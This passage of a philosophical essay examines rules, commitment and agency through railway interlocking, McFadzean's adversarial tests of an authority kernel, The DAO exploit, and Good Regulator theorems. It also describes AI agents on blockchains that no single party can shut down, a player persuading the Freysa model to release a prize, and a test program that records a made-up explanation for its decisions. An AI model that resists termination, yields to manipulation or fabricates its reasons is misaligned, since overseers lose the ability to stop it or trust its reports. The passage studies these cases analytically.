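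But a rule can be unbreakable for one party and breakable for another. The program can no more get past the gate than break a physical law, but the programmer can break the company's policy by removing a line from the list. The two signallers also show that people can hold a rule that a mechanism already enforces. While the tappet was in place, neither signaller could break the rule, but the first still accepted it. The objection does support the narrower point that, before the tappet was removed, a clean record was no evidence that either signaller deserved praise for keeping the routes apart.

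### What commitment adds, and how an agent can lose it

Suppose a derailed wagon lies across the line. No conflicting lever is reversed, so the frame lets the signaller clear the signal. A signaller committed to preventing collisions will leave it at danger, although nobody designed the locking for this case. The same commitment will stop the signaller from promising both drivers a clear run at nine o'clock, because that plan fails Bratman's filter. The frame, by contrast, has no effect until somebody pulls the second lever, by which time both trains may be waiting.

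An agent that holds a rule can also recognise when to break it. King objects to regimentation because it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who speeds in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. A robot that could not disobey would have led its owner into the road.

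Disobedience can also reveal that a rule is bad. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind of disobedience | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Punish it |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Waive the punishment |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images to get the ban changed | Punish it, but record it as a reason to review the rule |
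| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | Punish it, and ignore it when reviewing the rule |

A platform that made it impossible to post the images would lose this evidence about its ban. Slavkovik and colleagues worry that designers will be tempted to make violations impossible, because people are easier to constrain in a digital environment than in a physical one.

The main weakness of commitment is that an agent can drop it. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, a false belief is enough, so anyone who convinces the signaller that the express can no longer get through removes the signaller's goal of getting it through. A taxi that can make an exception for an emergency can also make one for a passenger who is pretending to be ill. The lever frame has no beliefs to change, so a railway has good reason to rely on the locking where it can list the dangerous combinations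 in advance. It also needs signallers who care about the trains, because they can respond to dangers that nobody listed, such as the wagons.

### A test for commitment

It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI system is committed to a rule or merely conforms to it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that does not require finding beliefs or desires inside the system, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. The tester picks a goal, such as obeying traffic laws, and changes the system's limitations, for instance by giving it less memory, less time or misleading information. A system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the goal if it keeps doing as well as its limitations allow, changing its strategy when it has to. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient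 for being committed to the goal.

Commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat when very hungry or to be polite, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another if the conditions under which it fails are a proper subset of those under which the other fails. Some commitments therefore can't be ranked against each other. If one person eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else and another does so only to avoid embarrassment, neither has the stronger commitment.

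The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from a rule with an exception. Two people eat meat on the island, but one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks veganism does not apply to starving people. Training in self-control might lead the first to refuse the meat, but it would make no difference to the second, whose rule allows eating it.

Fleig-Goldstein gives an example from two older language models. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had a real but limited commitment to rational norms. He finds such commitments "alien" because they fail in unfamiliar ways, as when a user asks for a picture of a room with no elephant and the model draws an elephant, apologises, and draws another.

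We can apply the test to a software gate with a fixed list, taking as the goal that no program deletes any files:

| Change | What a committed system would do | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The program repeats a forbidden command a thousand times | Keep blocking it | Keeps blocking it |
| A fault erases half of the list | Block whatever it can no longer check | Passes the commands that were erased |
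| Someone installs a new command that deletes files | Look for it and block it | Passes it |
| The gate gains access to a record of deleted files | Use the record to find commands it missed | Ignores the record |

The gate's success in the first row is not evidence of commitment, because Fleig-Goldstein requires that the change make the goal harder to achieve, so that the system has to compensate. Someone who has promised not to watch a series without their partner does not show commitment by keeping the promise after the sofa changes colour. In the other three rows the gate fails, so it has no commitment to protecting files, at least under these changes. Yet it blocks every command on its list as long as the list is intact, so by this test too, a mechanism can enforce a rule without being committed to it.

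If engineers programmed the gate to block everything whenever it could not read its list, it would pass the second row. It would then resemble a laptop that switches to a low-power mode, which Fleig-Goldstein accepts as a case of meta-reflection. He would have to attribute a very weak commitment to this gate, and he is willing to accept such results. He says that a toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it still worked when unplugged, fetched bread from the bread box and ordered more online when the box was empty. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might have a weak commitment to reaching low ground. He adds that weak commitments do not make a system responsible for what it does.

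Hart's gunman poses a more serious problem for the test. A frightened victim whose wallet is empty will search a coat, open a safe or offer a watch, adapting to each obstacle as the test requires. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the victim's commitment is limited, since it ends when the gunman leaves, and that it serves the further goal of staying alive. He says something similar about a system that recycles only to deceive people. But the victim does not accept any rule that gunmen ought to be paid. The test measures how persistently a system pursues a result, so it is better evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense than of Hart's internal point of view.

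Fleig-Goldstein considers a related objection, that committed agents must also be prepared to own up to their failures. He answers that recognising an error as an error and responding to it appropriately takes the same capacity that his test measures. After clearing the wrong signal, the first signaller would put it back to danger and report the mistake. When the gate passes an unlisted command that deletes a file, nothing in the gate registers the error.

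## An attempt to build authority first and agency second

A software gate can enforce a rule without being committed to it. David McFadzean's Axionic Agency project builds on this distinction. He first designs an architecture that enforces authority without interpreting anything, then adds what he thinks would make it an agent.

McFadzean self-published the papers between December 2025 and January 2026 under the name Axionic Agency Lab, with ChatGPT 5.2 listed as co-author. *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025), the post that announced the lab, discusses when a system counts as an agent at all. The methods and figures below come from a reader's study notes on the papers, not from the papers themselves. The index to the notes, *Axionic Papers* (2026), describes them as working interpretations and refers readers to the lab for the authoritative versions. *Axio Archive Study* (2026), a companion set of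 notes on the project's shorter posts, describes its method as "sequential sub-agent study", which suggests that AI programs wrote the summaries. Some errors of detail may therefore come from the notes rather than from McFadzean.

### Permission with a time limit

In the first stage, "authority" means permission to act, which a central program called the kernel enforces. It places no duties on anyone, so it is closer to control than to authority in Raz's sense. *Authority Without Delegation* sets out the basic rule that other programs may propose any action, but nothing happens until the system has reconstructed the proposal and authorised it for itself. This makes the system accountable for its actions but doesn't ensure that they are wise.

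*Epistemic Noise Tolerance in Constitutional Governance* (McFadzean, 2026) describes how the kernel grants permission. Time is divided into epochs, and a candidate program holds authority on a lease that expires. At the end of each epoch, the system checks a fixed set of commitments. The result is pass or fail, and the kernel counts consecutive failures. A candidate with too many cannot receive the next lease. If no candidate is eligible, authority lapses, and the counts then fall on a fixed schedule until a candidate qualifies again.

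Suppose three failures in a row disqualify a candidate, and both candidates have failed three times in a row. After a set number of epochs, the kernel lowers their failure counts and both can compete again, although neither has improved.

The kernel tests whether an action meets formal conditions, not whether the action is good or useful. The architecture therefore limits how long a bad candidate can hold authority but does not prevent harm in the meantime.

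McFadzean first tested the design by corrupting the results of the checks at random. With candidates that would otherwise pass about half the time, authority was still available 77.5% of the time at a 60% error rate, and no lapse lasted more than 20 epochs. In *Epistemic Interference Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery* (2026), constant interference at a 20% error rate even raised availability by 14%, apparently because it replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. But availability does not measure how well the system governs, and McFadzean acknowledges that the architecture allows a "zombie executive", which keeps its authority while the checks no longer track what it does.

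### About 90 runs and no permanent failure

The last experiment of this stage, in *Bounded State and Bounded Learning Are Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability* (2026), pitted the system against programs designed to disrupt it. Some of them learned during the run which tactics worked. McFadzean ran each configuration with ten seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. These are five of the configurations:

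| Adversary | Share of time that authority was available |
|---|---|
| None | 66.57% |
| Acts only when a candidate is close to losing eligibility | 99.9988% |
| Attacks at regular intervals (the more damaging of two settings) | 17.57% |
| Learns which of 16 timing patterns works best | 17.70% |
| Mixes five tactics and shifts towards those that succeed | 10.19% |

None of the roughly 90 runs had a terminal failure, meaning a lapse from which authority never returned. Even against the strongest adversary, which left authority available only about 10% of the time, each lapse ended within ten epochs. Learning did not always make an adversary more effective, since the program that learned when to attack did no more damage than one that attacked at regular intervals.

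From these runs McFadzean calculates, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a terminal failure is at most about 3.3% per run. That figure pools weak and strong adversaries. For the strongest adversary alone, ten runs without a failure only put the limit at about 26%. The stage's final paper, *Architectural Survivability Under Adversarial Pressure* (2026), gives a total of about 90 runs for five papers. That number fits the last experiment but can't be the total, because the interference tests alone took 260 runs and *Intentional Fixed Misuse Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery* (2026) reports another 130.

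A clock inside the kernel restores eligibility, and the experiment's rules kept every adversary outside the kernel, so none of them could stop the clock. The design therefore largely determines whether authority will return, and the runs are more informative about how often it will be available.

McFadzean acknowledges that a lapse is safe only where waiting is safe. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft cannot wait in mid-air for its autopilot to become eligible again. He also did not test adversaries that worked together, and leaves open whether several could prevent recovery by taking turns.

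He does not claim that the architecture is an agent. He thinks it can keep authority in existence, but that only an agent can decide what the authority is for. The kernel also fails the causal test of agency, because its eligibility rule stays the same whatever the leases lead to.

### Reasons that close off options

*From Power to Agency* (2026) explains why McFadzean begins with authority. The kernel has to work however badly the reasoning part behaves, so he builds it first and then lets reasons in through a narrow interface. His slogan, "Sovereignty with semantics, without semantic sovereignty", means that the system's reasons can affect what it may do, but no part gains power just by interpreting something.

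McFadzean (2026), in *Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency*, counts a system as an agent only if its own reasons are an indispensable cause of what it does. He wants to exclude systems that act first and then produce a plausible explanation. *Minimal Viable Reflective Agent* (2026) reports his first attempt, which works in five steps:

1. Justify: a generator writes a structured justification that cites the system's beliefs and preferences by their labels.
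2. Compile: a second program, the compiler, checks the form of the justification and turns it into a constraint. It makes no inferences and repairs nothing. If the form is wrong, the system does not act.
3. Mask: the constraint removes some of the available actions.
4. Select: a selector chooses among the remaining actions. It receives the mask and a description of the surroundings, but not the justification.
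5. Execute: the system carries out the chosen action.

Suppose preference P3 is not to delete records, and belief B7 is that action 4 would delete one. A justification that cites both can remove action 4. The selector then chooses from the remaining actions, with no information about why action 4 was removed. The compiler does not check whether beliefs are true, so action 4 stays unavailable even if B7 is false. *Axionic Agency — Interlude V* accepts this, and holds that agency depends on whether reasons constrain the system, not on whether they are correct.

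In the first test, the system had ten actions to choose from. Some were tempting, with a high reward, but violated its preferences. Others were safe and paid less. McFadzean compared four versions:

| Version | Steps completed | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 100% | 500 |
| Gate working | 50 | 76% | 414 |
| Justifications scrambled | Halted at step 1 | None recorded | None recorded |
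| Compiler bypassed | 50 | 100% | 500 |

McFadzean calls the 86 points lost by refusing tempting actions the "agency tax". Even with the gate, the system violated its preferences on 38 of the 50 steps. The constraint excluded no available action on half of the steps, so at least 13 of the violations happened on steps where it did exclude something.

The test shows that the justifications made a difference, because without the compiler the system earned the same reward and committed the same share of violations as the version with no gate. The order of the steps also shows that the justification came before the choice and limited it.

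However, the system's reasons can only rule out actions, not bring one about. If the system avoids action 4 because of P3 and takes action 7, the justification explains why it did not take action 4, but not why it took action 7 rather than one of the other eight. A signaller's reasons usually rule out some actions and bring about others. For example, the wish to let the express through explains both holding the goods train and clearing the express.

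### Removing one part at a time

McFadzean's main evidence comes from later versions, from which he removed one feature at a time. If the system merely got worse, he concluded that the feature was not essential. If it collapsed, he concluded that the feature was constitutive of agency, or part of what agency consists of. McFadzean (2026), in *Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency*, tested four features this way, and *The Load-Bearing Parts of Agency* (2026) describes what he thinks each removal left behind:

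| Feature | How McFadzean removed it | What was left, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Justification traces | Deleted the steps leading to each constraint but kept the constraint's label | Rule-following that the system did not author |
| Meaning during deliberation | Replaced names in the generator's prompt with code words | Manipulation of symbols, with no way to tell serious conflicts from trivial ones |
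| Reflection | Blocked changes to the record of past decisions | A fixed policy |
| Persistence | Reset the record between episodes | Disconnected episodes |

Each removal caused collapse with all five seeds. McFadzean excluded crashes and counted only failures such as the loss of "authored constraint-following". He also kept the record of past decisions the same length in the prompt, so that deleting its contents could not affect the system merely by shortening the prompt.

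The order of the tests raises a problem, though. When McFadzean ran the first two removals, the system had never written to its record, so he could not test reflection or persistence. He then connected the record and found that blocking or resetting it caused collapse. But the first two removals had already destroyed the earlier system's agency, so that system must have had agency without using the record. This suggests that the later version had come to depend on its record, not that every agent needs one.

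### Rules the system could not read

*Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)* (McFadzean, 2026) tested the role of meaning more directly. A program moved around a grid of 25 squares, collecting, stamping and delivering items. Its rules contained contradictions, which it could repair. In one version, the program could read each rule's condition and effect. In the other, meaningless labels replaced both, but the program still received a report of which rule had fired and when.

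The program succeeded in 100 of 100 attempts with readable rules and in 0 of 100 with opaque rules. The version with readable rules made ten repairs. The version with opaque rules made none, because its test for contradictions never detected one. Neither version failed the check on carrying out actions. McFadzean concludes that a system can act competently without understanding its rules, but cannot detect from collisions alone that the rules contradict each other.

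Suppose rule 7 requires a stamp on every parcel and rule 12 forbids stamps. Anyone who reads the two rules will see the contradiction, but a program that has only the rule numbers can't detect it by comparing conditions and effects. A clerk who knew only the numbers might still work it out from being told which rule each action broke, since stamping a parcel always breaks rule 12 and leaving it unstamped always breaks rule 7. McFadzean's program could not make that inference. *Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency* (2026), his post on the result, accepts that another system might learn its rules from such feedback, given enough training.

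### Does collapse show what agency consists of?

The removal test can show which parts a system needs for what it does, but not that the system is acting. A thermostat stops regulating the room if we remove its sensor. This does not make the sensor part of agency, because on most accounts the thermostat had no agency to begin with.

A halt is especially weak evidence. McFadzean built the gate so that nothing happens without a valid justification, so scrambling the justifications stopped the system at step 1. A software gate that blocks every command when it cannot read its list would do the same. This test confirms that the program follows its design. Yet in the paper on opaque rules, an immediate halt counts as collapse, as does success in 10% of tasks or fewer.

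The bypass test avoids this weakness, because the system went on acting and only its choices changed. McFadzean describes this change as a return to a non-agent, but the version without a gate is a non-agent only by his roadmap's definition. Under the roadmap, the baseline can have memory, use tools and respond to outcomes, but it can't have lasting preferences or justifications that gate its actions. On 5 January 2026, in *Architectures for Semantic-Phase–Safe Agency*, McFadzean had defined an agent as any system with a stable place where decisions occur and a sensitivity to what would happen otherwise. A baseline that responds to outcomes might well have met that definition. Nine days later he adopted a much stricter one, which the experiments rely on but provide no evidence for.

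The test can also fail systems that are clearly agents. A person who can no longer form lasting memories starts each morning from her old habits and values, much as McFadzean's program started each episode from its default record, but she still puts the kettle on because she wants tea. And an agent with a backup for every important part would degrade gradually, so by McFadzean's rule none of those parts would be essential.

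Changing a reason is more informative than removing it. *A Note on Verifiable Causal Agency* describes an earlier experiment with two programs, each of which had to make an unalterable record of its reasons before acting. One based its decisions on the reasons it recorded, while the other used hidden factors and recorded a made-up explanation. When the experimenter changed the factors each program had recorded as decisive, the first program's decisions changed as its reasons implied, and the second's did not. This test exposes a false explanation, which a halt cannot do. However, it only checks whether the stated reasons caused the decision, so a thermostat's rule would also pass.

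### A table of ready-made justifications

Suppose we replace the generator with a lookup table in which someone has already written a justification for every situation the system can meet. Each justification has the right labels and a valid derivation, so the compiler accepts it, the mask removes the forbidden actions, and the selector chooses from the rest. The system halts if we scramble the entries and behaves like the baseline if we bypass the compiler. The table therefore passes the first test, even though it doesn't weigh any reasons.

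The later requirements make the table larger but do not rule it out. The table can imitate reflection and persistence if each entry also specifies what to write in the record, and the system uses both the situation and the record to look up its next entry. In a grid of 25 squares with a few rules, the number of combinations is finite. If we replace the rules with meaningless labels, the system finds no matching entry and fails, as McFadzean's program did.

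McFadzean can answer that the table, with its record included, is a static policy, and he counts any system whose behaviour is equivalent to a static policy as collapsed. But any program with fixed instructions and a finite memory is also a static policy once we count its memory among its inputs. If equivalence to a table rules out agency, it may rule out his own system too. He could say instead that agency depends on whether a system works out its justifications or looks them up. That view is reasonable, and many philosophers would share it, but the removal test does not measure this difference.

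McFadzean has a better reply in the limits he states. He claims only that each of the four features is necessary within one class of systems. He does not claim that they are sufficient for agency in general, that the result holds for every architecture, or that living agents work this way. He also does not claim to solve the problem of aligning AI with human values or to handle vague rules.

This answers the case of the woman making tea, who does not belong to that class, and McFadzean need not call the lookup table an agent. But it does not answer the thermostat objection, because a necessary part of one design may have nothing to do with agency. The papers also go beyond the narrow claim. McFadzean concludes that any architecture without the four features is not a "non-reducible agent", and says that a system is not an agent at all unless its justifications constrain its choices. Read literally,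 that excludes the cat that opens a door to get out.

### Two meanings of "sovereign"

In the first stage, a system is sovereign if its architecture enforces authority and no component can bypass it. By the end of January, McFadzean was using a different criterion: "An agent is sovereign only if its reasons can stop it." *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*, another paper in the series, bases sovereignty on a chain of authorisation rather than intelligence or competence.

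The claim that sovereignty is not agency depends on the first meaning of "sovereign". In that sense, the kernel can be sovereign without being an agent, because it enforces authority but has no reasons. In the later sense, only an agent can be sovereign, so the kernel does not qualify. The second stage therefore changes the meaning of "sovereign" as well as adding agency.

A system also does not have final control just because its own reasons can stop it from acting. In the five-step system, the generator's reasons can exclude an action, but the compiler can reject those reasons for a fault of form, and the selector chooses among the actions that remain. No single part can both bring about and prevent an action without anything being able to overrule it. *Axionic Agency — Interlude VII* (2026) reports that McFadzean's later work returns to enforcement without reasons. In that work, authorities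 can conflict with none ranked above the others, and the kernel does not choose between them.

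## Does final control require someone who decides?

McFadzean could switch off his kernel whenever he liked, so its enforcement was final only inside the experiment. A smart contract is harder to stop. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers store and check, and it can hold and pay out money. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that no single person can change or stop a running contract, not even the person who deployed it, unless its code allows that.

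Suppose an insurer puts money into a contract that pays a farmer if an automatic rain gauge records less than 50 millimetres in June, and otherwise returns the money to the insurer. The contract can pay or withhold payment in the same sense that a thermostat can heat a room or let it cool. As long as nobody tampers with the gauge, neither the insurer nor the farmer can overrule the contract. The contract's control seems both two-sided and final, yet there is no more reason to call it an agent than to call the thermostat one. There are three main arguments that the control must nevertheless belong to an agent.

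### The argument from origin

The simplest argument is that somebody made the contract and somebody keeps it running:

1. Agents design every enforcement mechanism and keep it working.
2. Whoever designs a mechanism or keeps it working controls whatever it controls.
3. So agents control whatever an enforcement mechanism controls.

The first premise is true of contracts and lever frames but not of the brainstem centre that regulates breathing, because no agent designed it. A defender of the argument can limit it to artefacts.

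The second premise is mistaken because being given control by someone doesn't mean being controlled by them. A president who appoints a judge for life gives the judge control over verdicts but can't then decide a case. Similarly, if the programmer of the insurance contract dies in May, the contract still settles the payment in June, when the programmer can no longer ensure or prevent it. Treating a mechanism and its designers as a single agent, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat, doesn't help, because dead designers can't adapt the mechanism to anything new.

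A maker keeps control of a system for as long as they can intervene in it, whether or not they are present. A programmer who has left the company but still has the password to a software gate can change its rules, and so has power over it even while leaving it alone. The programmer of the insurance contract, by contrast, may be present and want to stop a payment but have no way to do so.

Keeping a mechanism working gives people control only if they could also make it work differently. A fitter who oils a lever frame could change how it works by taking out a tappet. By contrast, most people whose computers run a blockchain do not know that a particular contract exists, and the contract keeps running if any one of them leaves.

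*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes a similar distinction when it defines autonomy. An agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over it, regardless of who owns it or who gave it its goals. A person has authority over an agent if the agent is authorised to act on their behalf and they can revoke that authorisation. By this definition, a driverless car is not autonomous if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. An agent that got all its goals from its maker is autonomous if the maker kept no authority over how it pursues them.

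Things too simple to be agents can have such an authorisation too. The thermostat, which the paper calls a delegated system, has one because the person who sets the temperature can change or cancel its task. A system without such an authorisation is an "unmandated system". The insurance contract seems to be an example, since neither party can withdraw the instruction once the contract is running.

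Authority in this sense differs from the power to shut something down, which the paper assigns to the owner. Someone could lose the right to direct a machine and still be able to unplug it. A counterexample to the second premise must therefore be a mechanism whose makers have neither the authority nor the power. The insurance contract is such a mechanism.

An advocate could still argue that no such mechanism would exist if an agent had not made it. That is true of artefacts, but making something does not mean controlling it now, just as parents no longer control their adult children. The makers may still be responsible for what happens. Hu and Rong mention the idea of "moral entanglement", on which people can be responsible for what a system does later even if they don't control it day to day.

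### The argument from the exception

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) opens with his definition of the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which the normal legal order no longer works. Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, was writing in the Weimar Republic, whose constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. He argued that a constitution can say who may act in such a case, but can't specify in advance what will count as an emergency or what it will require. We can set out the argument like this:

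1. The sovereign is whoever settles the exceptional case.
2. Rules do not settle exceptional cases.
3. Settling a case without a rule takes judgement.
4. Only agents have judgement.
5. So the sovereign is an agent.

Even if rules determine who holds the highest office, as Hart argued, the argument implies that somebody has to fill it.

The second premise leaves out defaults. Rule-makers can add a single rule to cover every case they failed to foresee, such as "if nothing else applies, stop". Many mechanical railway signals fall back to "danger" under their own weight if the wire breaks, whatever broke it. The insurance contract could return the money if no reading arrives by 5 July, whatever the reason, and nobody would have to judge anything at the time.

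A follower of Schmitt can answer that stopping may be disastrous, since a government that halts during an invasion will lose the war. But the default still settles the case, even if it does so badly, and the first premise does not require the sovereign to settle cases well.

A better answer is that a default applies only when the mechanism detects that something is wrong. Schmitt's sovereign also decides *whether* there is an exception, and can declare one even when the ordinary rules give a clear but intolerable answer. If anyone can suspend the rules in such a case, that person has final control, even if they have never used it. So the argument depends on whether someone always has that power. Participants in Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, faced this question in 2016.

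### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, with no managers. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to fund. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Under its published terms, the code prevailed over any conflicting description.

Investors who wanted to leave could move their share into a new fund. The code sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance, so the receiving program could request another transfer in between. On 17 June 2016 someone used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly. They moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund, where The DAO's rules held it for several weeks.

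Ethereum's developers first proposed a software update that would have frozen the money, but dropped it after discovering that it would expose the network to attack. On 20 July most participants adopted a different update, which changed the ledger so that The DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, went to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand.

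These events count against the argument from origin, at least as it applies to designers. The fund's programmers could not get the money back. Ethereum's developers could write new software but could not make anyone run it. The override came from the people running the network at the time, so the argument is stronger when applied to those who keep a mechanism working than to those who design it.

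Schmitt's argument gets more support. The code had already settled the case, and a default for unforeseen cases would not have helped, because nothing in the code marked the withdrawals as abnormal. People judged that the rule should not apply, and their judgement prevailed on one ledger. Even on Ethereum Classic, the code's result stood partly because enough people decided to accept it.

But Schmitt's sovereign is hard to find here. Thousands of participants each chose which software to run, and their choices produced two incompatible ledgers. As with the electorate whose referendums conflict, no single agent made the decision.

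The power to override was also hard to use. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code on which many Ethereum wallets depended, which froze about 500,000 ether. The owners asked for another change to the ledger and did not get one. Participants would not split the network over a contract as small as one farmer's insurance. They could still jointly overrule the contract, so it lacks final control if we count them as part of the system. People who call a contract unstoppable assume that the participants will not act together. On that assumption, the contract's control is final if we count the participants as part of its environment.

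### AI agents that nobody can stop alone

Hu and Rong describe AI agents that run on infrastructure of this kind. Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, so it can spend money without anyone's permission, including to rent the computers it runs on. These computers may belong to volunteers around the world, and their protected hardware keeps even their owners from reading or altering the agent's program. A cloud company can shut down an ordinary AI agent, but there may be no single party that can shut down one of these.

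They call this condition sovereignty, in a deliberately narrow sense: in practice, nobody can end the system's operation alone. They also call it "negative sovereignty", because it is resistance to being terminated and does not include any power to command. It comes in degrees, which depend on how "hard" the infrastructure is, and it can cover some of an agent's activities and not others:

| System | What nobody can override alone | Where others keep power over it |
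|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun, where AI agents issue their own tokens and can create new agents | Whether an agent keeps running, and its keys | Few points, though agents need money to pay for computing |
| Truth Terminal, a model with a social media account that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from an investor | Some of its activity | The social media company can suspend the account |
| Freysa, a model that guarded a prize while players tried to talk it into paying out | Its decisions about the prize | Everything outside the game |

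Players could win the prize only by persuading Freysa to release it, and one did in November 2024. Freysa's decision was final, but a convincing falsehood could change it, just as it could change the signaller's commitments.

Hu and Rong separate sovereignty from autonomy, by which they mean acting without continuous human direction. A capable agent on a company's servers can be autonomous without being sovereign, and a program that follows rigid rules can be sovereign with hardly any autonomy. This only partly supports the view that final control does not require an agent, because a system can be impossible to stop without controlling what happens. For example, no one can switch off a satellite that has lost contact with Earth, but the satellite may control nothing.

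Their definition also concerns what one party can do alone. They accept that many parties acting together might succeed where each would fail, as happened with The DAO. They also accept that an agent that needs money for computing depends on whoever supplies it. They argue from examples and do not measure how hard any of these systems would be to stop.

Their main worry is accountability. The company that owns the cables is not responsible for internet traffic, the people who run the blockchain are not responsible for each contract, and the owner of the protected hardware can't see what it is running. A court might hold someone responsible for deploying the agent but find nobody who could carry out an order to stop it.

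### The argument from competence

A different argument starts from what it takes to control something well:

1. Final control over an outcome requires regulating that outcome well.
2. Every good regulator of a system has a model of it.
3. Anything that regulates a system by means of a model is an agent.
4. So final control requires an agent.

The second premise comes from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, researchers have cited their paper more than 1,700 times but disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

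Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Suppose half of all days are cold, half are warm, and a regulator can turn the heating on or off:

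| | Cold day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|
| Heating off | 10 degrees | 20 degrees |
| Heating on | 20 degrees | 30 degrees |

A regulator that heats whenever a coin lands heads produces 10 degrees on a quarter of days, 20 on half and 30 on a quarter, so the temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. One that heats only on cold days produces 20 degrees every day, so the entropy is zero.

The proof has two steps. First, an optimal regulator never lets the same state lead to different outcomes. If it did, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. Second, if several actions lead to the same outcome in some state, we can keep just one without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore assigns exactly one action to each state through a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model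 because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping", as "on" stands for "cold" in the example.

Conant and Ashby concede that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. Wentworth (2021) raises more serious objections in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Making the regulator work from other data fixes this, but even then the theorem shows only that the best simple regulator *behaves like* one that first works out the state, not that anything inside it does so.

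Suppose the heating also has a full-power setting that brings the room to 35 degrees in any weather. A regulator that always uses this setting achieves zero entropy too. It counts as optimal although the room is unbearable, and as a "model" although it behaves the same way in both kinds of weather. In a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader illustrates the problem with calling such a regulator optimal by describing a city where the regulator does nothing and the streets are always full of rubbish. Another reader replies that "good" here only meant good at keeping outcomes regular. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this notion of a model is too permissive for the theorem to be evidence that regulators need models.

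### When a regulator really needs a model

Wentworth's repair adds a reason to store information. Imagine a signaller who reads the log at the start of a shift, takes notes and hands the log back. Later someone phones with a problem about one of the trains, and the signaller has to act on the notes and the call alone. Wentworth proves that the notes must contain a model under four conditions:

- The signaller makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
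- Information arrives in stages, first the log and then the call.
- Notes are costly, so the signaller keeps as few as the best decisions allow.
- The possible calls vary enough. Whenever two logs imply different things about the trains, the best response to at least one possible call differs too.

If X is the log, S the actual state of the trains and M the notes, then M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′). The notes, in whatever code the signaller uses, must record how likely each arrangement of trains is given the log, and nothing else, which makes them a model in the ordinary sense. The result doesn't apply to a lever frame, which is given the same kind of question every time and stores nothing about trains.

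Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, replaced the varied calls with changes in the environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the change but cannot experiment. To choose well, the doctor must understand how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. They prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, all the causal relations that bear on the result can be recovered from the best decisions under a large set of such changes. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the relations can be recovered approximately.

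They call this result a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It covers only tasks in which the decision does not change the environment that the outcome depends on, such as predicting the temperature. They expect it to extend to tasks in which the decision does change that environment, such as heating a room.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers actions that do change the environment, and varies the goals instead of the conditions. For example, a robot might have to press a stiff button that works only some of the time. We let it choose between two goals: turn left and then have at most 69 of 100 presses work, or turn right and then have at least 70 work. The robot cannot change how often the button works, so a competent robot's first turn shows which result is more likely. If it turns right here but left when we raise the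 numbers to 70 and 71, the button works about 70% of the time.

By repeating this for every action and state, we can reconstruct the probabilities that govern the robot's whole environment. Suppose the robot can handle goals with up to n steps, and achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of some change and P̂ is our estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

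With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and 0.053 for goals of 201 steps. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything, if δ is below one half. In Cifuentes's proof, the best agent may wander at random after its first choice, because the goals have no time limit. He notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

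### Does having a model make a regulator an agent?

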